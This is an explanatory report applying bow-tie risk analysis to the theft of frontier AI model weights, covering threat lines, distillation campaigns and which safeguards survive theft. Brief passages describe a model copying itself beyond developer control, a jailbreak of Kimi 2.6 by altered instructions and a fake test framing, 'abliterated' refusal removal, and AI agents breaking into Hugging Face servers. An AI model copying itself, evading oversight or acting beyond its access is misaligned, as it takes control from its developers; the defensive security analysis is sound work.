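# Bow-tie analysis of the theft of frontier AI model weights

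## The bow-tie method and what it protects here

Bow-tie analysis is a risk assessment method that maps one unwanted event in a diagram shaped like a bow tie. The event is in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Measures that can stop the event go between the causes and the event, and measures that can limit the damage go between the event and the consequences. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries developed the method for accidents such as explosions and leaks. Here the event is the theft of the weights of a frontier AI model, meaning a model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

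### Weights

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers used in those multiplications. They start out random, and during training a program, rather than an engineer, adjusts them repeatedly until the output is close to what the developer wants. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the inside of such a system as free variables fitted to data, for which developers lack any complete blueprint. Most of what a developer pays for in training is therefore contained in one large set of numbers.

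A copy of those numbers is enough to run the model, because the other ingredients are much easier to get. The thief needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights, and software that carries out the calculations in the right order. Free versions of this software exist. If the file doesn't include the details of the model's design, the thief may have to work some of them out, but that is far less work than training. The thief then has the model itself, whereas distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first, yields only an imitation of its behaviour. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes the same distinction, and its model of the attack assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. That is reasonable, because each stage of the calculation uses the output of the one before, so a gap in the middle spoils everything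 after it.

The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. Copying leaves the original in place, so nothing is visibly missing, and the thief can easily make more copies. A developer who finds one copy and has it deleted still does not know how many others exist. The developer can cut off a paying customer by closing the account, because the customer's requests go to the developer's own machines. A thief can run stolen weights on separate machines with no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot cut off access.

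### The parts of the diagram

The fullest guidance on drawing bow-ties is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Energy Institute in London and the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The book distinguishes eight elements, and a pan of oil on a kitchen stove illustrates all of them.

The hazard is the hot oil, which is useful but does harm if the cook loses control of it. The top event is the moment the cook loses control, when the oil has caught fire but nobody is hurt yet. A well-chosen top event falls after the causes and before the damage, so that there are ways both to prevent it and to limit the harm afterward. The threats are the causes, such as the cook leaving the room and forgetting the pan, or the stove's thermostat sticking at full heat. Each one starts a threat line that runs to the top event. On the right, each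 consequence line ends in a particular harm, such as burns to the cook or a fire that spreads through the house at night.

Barriers sit on these lines. A sensor that cuts the power when the pan overheats is a preventive barrier, because it can stop a threat line before the oil ignites. A fire blanket and a smoke alarm are mitigating barriers. The alarm doesn't protect the kitchen, but it counts as mitigation because it reduces the harm by getting people out.

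Barriers also decay, as when burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm so often that somebody takes out the battery. The toast is a degradation factor, a condition that weakens a barrier without itself starting a fire. An alarm with a sealed battery would be a degradation control. Beginners tend to draw such controls on the main line as if they were barriers, which makes the kitchen look safer than it is, because a sealed battery only keeps the alarm working.

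The same parts, carried over to the theft of weights, look like this:

| Part | In the theft of weights |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A dangerous capability held in a copyable file |
| Top event | A usable copy is in the hands of someone the developer did not authorise |
| Threat | For example, an employee with legitimate access copies the file |
| Consequence | For example, the thief uses the model to attack computer networks |
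| Preventive barrier | For example, a cap on how much data can leave the system in a day |
| Mitigating barrier | For example, the developer removed a dangerous ability from the model before the theft |
| Degradation factor | For example, a manager grants an exception to the cap for convenience |
| Degradation control | For example, every exception expires after a week |

The diagram joins two older ones, the fault tree and the event tree. A fault tree starts from a failure, called the top event, and works backwards, using AND and OR gates to show which combinations of smaller failures could produce it. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forwards, branching at each safety measure according to whether the measure works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which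 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. A fault tree laid on its side, with an event tree attached at the top event, has the outline of a bow-tie.

The bow-tie then leaves most of the logic unshown. CCPS and the Energy Institute point out that the threats are in effect joined by OR, since any one of them can cause the top event, and that each barrier represents an AND, since something must put a demand on the barrier and the barrier must fail. The right-hand side leaves out every branch on which a barrier works and the outcome is good. The resulting diagram is easier for a non-specialist to read.

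The hidden logic still permits arithmetic. If a threat arises at rate *R*, and the barriers on its line fail with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then the top event follows from that threat at the rate

*R* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Suppose the cook forgets the pan twice a year and the sensor fails one time in a hundred. Forgotten pans then cause an oil fire 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years. If the fire blanket fails one time in four, the fire spreads once in two hundred years. This multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) calls that assumption much less reasonable when the threat is an adversary with access to the network.

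### Origin and standard guidance

The method came out of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British chemical company, but exactly when is uncertain. The usual account, which appears in *BowTie*, a British government news story, puts the first mention in course notes for a lecture at the University of Queensland in 1979. *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996* instead cites James Hawksley, a former ICI safety adviser, who remembers his colleague David Gill presenting the technique on an internal course in 1975. Gill's paper went into the 1979 version of the course notes, which staff at the University of Queensland received only in 2007. If this is right, the university had little to do with inventing the method. The 1975 date rests on Hawksley's memory alone, but the detail about the notes makes the second account more convincing.

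For a decade, few companies used the bow-tie method. Then, in 1988, the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded, and Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that operators understood far too little about their hazards. According to The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, Shell funded research into the method around 1990 and later made it the company standard. Other industries followed. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority worked with industry specialists to draw a set of bow-ties for the main risks in aviation, according to its own account, *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology*.

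Bow-ties are popular, but De Ruijter and Guldenmund's review *The bowtie method* (2016) found no consistent approach in the literature. It divided the diagrams into two types. Quantitative bow-ties combine a fault tree, an event tree and barriers to calculate a risk. Qualitative ones use simpler chains of cause and effect to explain a risk to an audience. De Ruijter and Guldenmund accepted both types, provided that people say which one they are using.

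The 2018 book was an attempt to make qualitative bow-ties more consistent. According to a conference paper of the same title by Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), users had no common vocabulary (degradation factors, for instance, used to be called "escalation factors") and no rules for what counted as a barrier. One drilling contractor had produced a diagram with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers, which could persuade managers that an accident was impossible. With strict criteria, Johnson and colleagues expect between one and five barriers on each threat line. The book does not have the force of a standard, because CCPS publishes it as a "concept book", its label for newer techniques on which the industry has yet to agree.

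*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the international standard IEC 31010:2019 as guidance on choosing among risk assessment techniques at different stages of the work. Bow-tie analysis is one of many techniques the standard lists, and it entered the discussion of advanced AI from that list.

### From accidents to security and AI

Security researchers had already begun to put deliberate acts among the causes on the left of the diagram. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) surveys a variant in which an attack tree, a diagram of the steps open to an attacker, is attached to the basic events of the fault tree. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) uses an example whose top event is the failure of an internet name server, which may have an innocent or a malicious cause.

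Meanwhile, engineers had applied bow-ties to machines with learned components. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) drew one for a self-driving car that meets an obstruction in the road, and let the strength of each barrier vary with conditions. One barrier became less likely to work as rain grew heavier and did not work at all if the radar failed. Across 600 simulated drives, their running risk estimate correlated strongly with collisions. Researchers can stage such an event hundreds of times to see how often each barrier holds, which they cannot do with the theft of weights.

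An early proposal to use the bow-tie for frontier AI came from Koessler and Schuett (2023), of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their paper, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviews ten techniques from other industries and recommends the bow-tie, though less strongly than some of the others. It credits Chin with an earlier bow-tie, from 2022, on the deployment of a harmful AI system. The paper's own main example is a model copying itself during or just after training. The causes include access to additional hardware and the ability to persuade people to provide it. The preventive controls include air gapping (keeping a system physically disconnected from networks) and requiring several people to authorise access. One consequence is uncertainty about whether anyone has found all the copies.

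They say a bow-tie focuses attention on controls, takes less time than other techniques, is readable by a company's leadership or auditors, and may reveal gaps. They also warn that it can over-simplify, because the diagram assumes a linear chain of causes and ignores interactions between different causes, consequences and controls. They therefore consider it unsuitable for a problem such as competition between AI companies, where the factors all affect one another. They add that a bow-tie often records what its makers already knew.

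CCPS and the Energy Institute had rejected part of this criticism in advance. They held that drawing a bow-tie as a set of lines does not commit anyone to a linear theory of accidents, and that analysts may use any method to decide what goes on the lines. This is a fair defence of how the diagram is drawn, but it helps less with the finished diagram, because a reader sees only separate lines and any calculation multiplies along them. An insider who copies the weights and also switches off the logs affects both sides of the diagram at once, and no line shows the connection.

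The bow-tie is an established but minor tool in the recent literature on AI risk. Touzet and colleagues list it among the standard ways of building a scenario, alongside the fault tree and the event tree, with "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" as the central event. They insist that a scenario should lead to estimates of likelihood and harm that explicitly account for the dependencies between steps. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals of this more quantitative kind in detail. One estimates risk scenario by scenario, and the other uses Bayesian networks, which represent how one event changes the probability of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates layered defences with the simpler "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. A bow-tie also shows which layers stand in the way of which threat.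 It has proved useful in interviews as well. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), researchers asked developers of AI agents to place a risk they had tried to mitigate at the centre of a bow-tie, fill in both sides, and describe the difficulties and trade-offs of each control.

Searches of the preprint literature found no published bow-tie with the theft of weights as its top event. The searches did not cover company websites, forums or the press, so one may exist there. Developers may also have drawn such diagrams and kept them private because, as Koessler and Schuett note, a detailed bow-tie would show a malicious reader where the defences are weak. Their example of the self-copying model is the closest published example. The outcome is much the same, with a copy outside the developer's control, but the model copies itself instead of being stolen by someone else.

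### The running example

The worked diagram uses an invented developer whose model has one trillion parameters, or learned numbers. The developer stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, so the weights occupy 1 terabyte. At 16 bits each, they would occupy 2 terabytes. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy and do not describe any particular company's model.

A terabyte is harder to send out of a data centre unnoticed than the customer records or passwords that network intruders usually take, even though it fits on a portable drive that costs less than a phone. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights and the predictable work of a server running a language model as the defender's two main advantages.

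The analyst first defines the top event and the harms that follow from it, because every later decision depends on what counts as a theft. The analyst then identifies the possible thieves and their routes, which form the threat lines, and adds preventive barriers to those lines, including the limits on outgoing data that the size of the file makes possible. The right-hand side is filled in next, in order of time: what the developer can do once it discovers a theft, what it could have built into the model beforehand, and what could still prevent serious harm when the developer can do nothing more. It makes sense to test whether each barrier works and whether several could fail together only once all the barriers are on the diagram. The analyst can then calculate which barriers reduce the risk most.

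## Defining the theft and what follows from it

### Where to put the top event

A theft of weights takes time, so the analyst has to choose which moment to put in the middle of the diagram. It could be when a thief gains read access (the ability to open the weights file), when a complete, usable copy leaves the developer's control, or when somebody uses that copy to do harm, perhaps much later.

The choice of top event determines which side of the diagram a barrier falls on. For example, an egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It is a mitigating barrier if the top event is read access, because it acts after that event, but a preventive barrier if the top event is the escape of a usable copy, because it acts before.

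| Barrier | If the top event is read access | If it is the escape of a usable copy | If it is the first misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve access to the weights | Preventive | Preventive | Preventive |
| Egress limit | Mitigating | Preventive | Preventive |
| Developer removes a dangerous ability before release | Mitigating | Mitigating | Preventive |
| Victims of an attack restore their computers from backups | Mitigating | Mitigating | Mitigating |

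The choice of top event also changes its reported frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief gains read access once in five years, that the egress limit fails one time in ten, that every successful thief attempts some misuse, and that the removal of the dangerous ability fails one time in two. The top event then occurs 0.2 times a year if it is defined as read access, 0.02 times if it is the escape of a copy, and 0.01 times if it is the first misuse. The rate of misuse is 0.01 a year in every case. A developer could therefore report a top event twenty times rarer by changing only the definition, so anyone comparing two developers' diagrams should compare the definitions first.

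Read access comes too early to be the top event, the loss of control. The developer's own servers read the weights whenever they answer a customer, and some engineers have access as part of their jobs. If read access were the top event, it would happen for an insider on the day the company granted that access, leaving no room on the left of the diagram for barriers against the theft itself. An intruder who can read the file but hasn't moved it can't yet run the model elsewhere, and the developer can still close the connection. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that most uses of the weights don't require flexible read access to the whole file. A developer can therefore put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying, and these belong on the left as a barrier between reading and stealing.

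The first misuse of the stolen model comes too late to be the central event of the diagram. The developer may have lost control of the weights months before, and will probably not see the misuse when it happens. A state that quietly uses the model for research might never do anything that looks like an attack, so the event might have no date. Centering the diagram on the first misuse would also put the developer's measures on the same side as measures that only governments or potential victims can take, so readers could not tell how much the developer can do alone.

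The theft is better defined as the escape of a usable copy, because that is the last point at which the developer can stop it. After that, the thief needs only the model's design, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that this power costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, a billion tokens cost less than $5,000, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact prices.

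Under this definition, the top event may go unnoticed when it occurs. That is acceptable in a bow-tie analysis, because the top event doesn't have to be visible. It does have to be a definite moment, so that everyone agrees on what comes before and after it.

### Boundary cases

From here on, theft means that someone the developer did not authorise has a usable copy of the weights. Several cases are unclear until the analyst decides what "usable" and "authorise" mean, which is best done before drawing the bow-tie diagram.

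Partial copies are the hardest to classify. In the running example, a thief with 100 of the 1,000 gigabytes has very little, but one with 990 might be able to repair the gap with some further training. The sensible test is whether the copy runs well enough to have the dangerous capability named as the hazard. Size is a poor test because a thief who compresses the file first takes far fewer bytes and may still have the whole model in slightly worse form. Pieces taken at different times count together. An encrypted copy isn't usable without the key, so the top event occurs once the thief has both.

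Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during and after training. An early one may be too weak to matter. A late one matters as much as the finished model, and its theft can be worse, because a checkpoint saved before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests will not refuse them. The most capable weights may also belong to a model that the public cannot use. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, as available only to participants in Project Glasswing, while a second model, Fable, offers some of its abilities to everyone else. A diagram that covered only Fable's weights would omit those of Mythos, which are more dangerous.

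Developers also place copies of the weights with cloud companies, which run the model for customers. The developer authorised these copies, so holding them is not theft. The top event occurs if an outsider takes one, or if the cloud company's staff copy it for a purpose outside the agreement. The threat lines therefore have to start at every place that holds the weights, including places where the developer doesn't control security.

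The same reasoning applies to leaks by authorised recipients. If a researcher receives the weights under an agreement and posts them online, the top event happens when the first unauthorised person has a copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Deliberate publication by the developer is different because the developer has authorised everyone. RAND excludes published models because it sees no value in guarding particular copies of a public file.

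Someone may also use a model without permission and without stealing its weights, for example by using a stolen password, opening a false account, or breaking into the developer's servers and running the model there. Such use can do serious harm, but it needs its own diagram because the model stays on machines that the developer can switch off, and the measures against such use are mostly different.

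*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's earlier framework to the theft of know-how, meaning the methods that make AI systems better. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can pass on a few of them in a short conversation. An egress limit designed to stop a terabyte-sized transfer would not prevent this. The paper identifies 44 routes of attack and treats compartmentalisation (dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it) as the central defence.

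### Distillation as a separate top event

Distillation is the boundary case on which people disagree most. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* covers the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and includes distillation among the routes of attack it considers. That scope suits a list of everything a developer should worry about, but it works badly in a bow-tie because distillation and the theft of weights share almost no preventive barriers. A distiller collects answers through the service that the developer sells, so securing the weights file makes no difference. The main defence is checking customers' accounts, which does nothing against a thief inside the data centre. Distillation also has no single moment of loss, since the imitation improves gradually as the answers accumulate, and the developer can still cut off the supply. The two also differ in law. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune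 that current American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that distillation is already common. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

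Anthropic later alleged a larger case. In a June 10 letter to two US senators, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, Euronext reported. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* (2026), the requests targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the planning a model does when it carries out a long task on its own. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

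Those totals average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing. If each answer ran to 1,000 words, or roughly 6 kilobytes, all 28.8 million would come to only about 170 gigabytes, a sixth of the size of the weights file in the running example, and all of it would have left by the route meant for customers.

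In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

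The advisory is strong evidence that the campaigns took place, but weaker evidence on the Chinese government's role and some details. The agencies wrote that the government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offered this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August, so they presumably mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. The two accounts aren't fully independent, since the agencies drew partly on what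 the industry had disclosed. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls it already supported. Chinese companies aren't the only ones to distil. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI, according to Engadget.

Counts of exchanges and tokens measure the distillers' effort, but they are weak evidence of how much ability the distillers gained. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the agencies say was trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, gives some idea of the gain. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Moonshot concedes that K3 trails the best American models overall but claims that it beat Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. It is unknown how much of that performance came from distillation rather than Moonshot's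 own work.

A bow-tie for theft alone therefore misses the case where a developer protects its weights perfectly but a rival acquires much of the same dangerous capability by distilling the model's outputs. Analysts can cover both routes by drawing two bow-ties with different left-hand sides and comparing their right-hand sides, which overlap a great deal. The comparison also affects how much harm to attribute to a theft. If a state could get most of the capability by distillation within a year, stealing the weights gives it the remaining capability and saves it up to a year.

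### Three consequence lines

The right-hand side of the bow-tie starts after a copy of the weights has been stolen. Most of the possible consequences fall into three groups, which need different barriers.

On one line, a state runs the model for military, intelligence or AI research purposes. There is no public case of this with stolen frontier weights, so the argument relies on the similar case of distillation. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, for uses that include offensive cyber operations, disinformation and mass surveillance. Stolen weights would serve the same purposes better because they are the original model. A state also has reason to keep the theft secret, to avoid retaliation and to prevent rivals from getting the same model, so it may use the model for years without any event that an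 outsider could notice.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. It cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training, but this is a company's description of its own product and leaves open how much the model contributed. If the argument is right, the harm from the research branch of this line can outlast the stolen model. Research done with the weights goes into the thief's next model, so it still helps the thief after a weapon based on those weights is outdated. The analyst should therefore end this branch at "the state builds a stronger model sooner" and give it its own estimate.

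On another line, criminals or terrorists use the model for cyber or biological attacks. They need not be the people who stole it, because a thief can sell a copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes growing evidence, mostly from AI companies' own security analyses, that malicious actors already use AI tools in real cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would provide this help, but a stolen copy would run without many of the safeguards added in case they did. The line should split near its end, because stopping an attack on a hospital's computers takes entirely different measures from stopping someone from growing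 a pathogen.

On the remaining line, somebody publishes the weights and anyone can use them. The thief may do this on purpose or lose control of the copy. Models that developers published voluntarily show what to expect. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated". The term refers to a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. Within a week, Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, got Moonshot's openly available Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons by changing the model's standing instructions and persuading it that it was in a test environment. Mindgard is the only source for this result and has a commercial interest in it. Regardless of that result, when people run a model on their own machines, its developer cannot see what they do with it.

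Publication also has a benefit, because defenders get the model too. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July 2026 letter that openly available models strengthen defence. Hugging Face, for example, recently used such models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the companies' claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Stolen weights would probably help defenders less than the companies hope, because the law would discourage hospitals and banks, but not criminals, from running a stolen model.

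One line can also lead to another. A state's copy may leak, and publication gives the model to criminals who might otherwise have bought it. To avoid counting their attacks twice, the analyst can use the criminal line only for copies that stay private and assign everything that happens after publication to the publication line.

### Which safeguards survive

When a developer sells access to a model, most of the safeguards run on the developer's machines, so they don't work on a stolen copy. These safeguards don't belong on the right-hand side of the diagram.

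| Safeguard | What it does while the developer runs the model | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Keep out banned users and customers in excluded countries | Lost: the thief needs no account |
| Usage monitoring | Finds patterns of abuse across many requests | Lost: the developer no longer sees the requests |
| Output classifiers | Separate programs that block dangerous answers | Lost: the thief can run the model without them |
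| Standing instructions | Text that the developer places ahead of each request to guide the model's behaviour | Lost: the thief writes new ones |
| Withdrawal | The developer closes an account or takes the model offline | Lost: it affects only the developer's own service |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline dangerous requests | Travels with the weights, but the thief can try to undo it |
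| Removal of a dangerous ability | Leaves the model unable to help much even when it complies | Travels with the weights, but the thief can try to restore the ability |

Monitoring has only one row in the table, but losing it also undermines several other measures that depend on it. CBS News reports that when Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had used a stolen copy, Anthropic would not have known and could have done none of this.

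Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on openly available weights are "effectively meaningless". This is correct for the rows marked as lost but too sweeping for the last two, which are part of the weights. How long those two hold against a determined thief depends on how the developer built them in. They also depend on which file the thief took, because a checkpoint saved before refusal training has no such training to undo.

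Only those last two rows can therefore appear as mitigating barriers in a bow-tie for stolen weights. The other five belong in the diagrams for distillation and for unauthorised use of the developer's service, where they are effective. An assessor who finds account checks or output classifiers to the right of the top event should remove them before reviewing the rest of that side.

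## Who could steal the weights, and by what routes

### Writing a threat line

A usable threat on the left side of the diagram names an actor, a route, and the access that the actor gains. "Hacking" is too vague to show which barriers would help. A more useful entry is "A criminal group hides malicious code in a free software library, an engineer installs it, and the group gets the passwords saved on the engineer's laptop." A reader can tell from this that the developer should check new libraries and keep important passwords off laptops, and that a taller fence around the data centre won't help. If two engineers read the same threat and come up with entirely different barriers, the threat needs more detail.

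The developer in the running example needs at least three such lines.

| Line | Actor | Route | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intrusion | A foreign intelligence agency | Breaks into the network through a software flaw that nobody has reported | Control of the servers that hold the weights |
| Insider | An engineer on the team that runs the model | Uses the access that the job requires | The weights file |
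| Supply-chain compromise | A criminal group | Plants malicious code in software that the developer installs | Passwords and keys from engineers' machines |

Some of these actors have more steps left than others before the top event. The engineer already has the file and only needs to get it out, while the criminal group has some passwords but still has to find the servers.

Real attacks also combine lines. An intelligence agency can bribe an engineer or buy stolen passwords from criminals. To avoid counting such an attack twice, the analyst can put it on the line whose barriers it would face. A bribed engineer copies the file the same way a disgruntled one does, so both belong on the insider line, regardless of who paid the bribe.

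### Five classes of attack

A barrier that stops a hobbyist may not slow down an intelligence agency, so each line also needs an estimate of the attacker's resources. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The table gives the rough upper end of each class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
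|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with some expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal tools and servers for attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
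| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

A class describes an operation rather than an organisation. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. The same state could therefore attack one developer at OC4 and another at OC5, depending on how much it wants each model. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks of the class with the same number.

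RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though insiders have far less money and expertise. The defensive measures overlap only partly, so a developer that can keep out a criminal gang may still be unable to stop one of its own researchers. This is a good reason to give insiders a separate line in the diagram.

### State intrusion

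There is no public case involving frontier weights, so the evidence for this line has to come from other targets. The closest is probably Google. Nevo and colleagues list it among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security, citing a 2010 Wired article that reported the intruders could alter Google's source code. Google said at the time that the attack came from China and that the intruders had taken intellectual property. Source code was a similar target to weights because it was valuable, easy to copy, and had to be accessible to many employees. However, the case is sixteen years old, and code is much smaller than a frontier model. The case shows that skilled intruders can reach a company's most important files, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would succeed today.

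There is better evidence on how many attacks states can afford. American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents obtained by the Washington Post. North Korea's alleged cyber budget is $400 million to $800 million, enough for 40 to 80 operations at the OC4 limit of $10 million each. The true number could be higher, because states can reuse the tools they develop. RAND warns that the common practice of judging security by the cost of a break-in from scratch overstates the cost to a state that already has the tools.

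Most of RAND's analysis assumes that the state is foreign and wants to remain undetected. A developer would find it much harder to protect the weights from its own government if that government were willing to use force or legal pressure. The developer's analyst should draw this as a separate threat on the bow-tie diagram, because barriers such as staff vetting and network monitoring do little against an official who can order the company to give access to the weights.

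### Insiders

The best-documented insider case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

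The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a specialised network card. The Justice Department does not mention model weights in its description. Ding therefore took information that would help someone build the machines for training and running large models, but he did not cause the top event as defined here.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).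 Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). The case is strong evidence that a trusted engineer can steal AI secrets for a long time, but weaker evidence that a state was behind the theft.

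Ding's uploads continued for about a year, so whatever monitoring Google had did not stop them. He arranged for an intern to use his identity badge, which made it look as if he was at the office while he was pitching his company in China. A badge reader records where the card is, so its log doesn't prove where the employee is. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years in prison, but the total sentence was less than a year, so criminal penalties may deter insiders less than the maximum implies.

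The difference in size limits the comparison. Even at a megabyte a page, 2,000 pages come to 2 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the 1-terabyte weights file in the running example. Google missed documents taken gradually, but it might have noticed the transfer of a terabyte.

The insider line should also cover authorised recipients outside the company, whom the developer can't vet or monitor in the same way.

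### Suppliers and vendors

Supply-chain attacks are the route with the most evidence from 2026. Programmers build on packages, which are pieces of shared software downloaded from public collections. An attacker who alters a popular package can reach everyone who installs the new version. In May a criminal group called TeamPCP released Mini Shai-Hulud, a program that spread itself this way. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, counted more than 160 compromised packages. TeamPCP then published the program's code, and other criminals soon adopted it.

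OpenAI was one of the victims. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the program infected two employees' devices through a common package and took a limited number of credentials (passwords and digital keys) from the code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached its production systems or intellectual property. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced them as a precaution. After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that would have blocked the download, but the two devices hadn't received them yet, so a bow-tie diagram that showed this barrier as complete would have been wrong about those devices.

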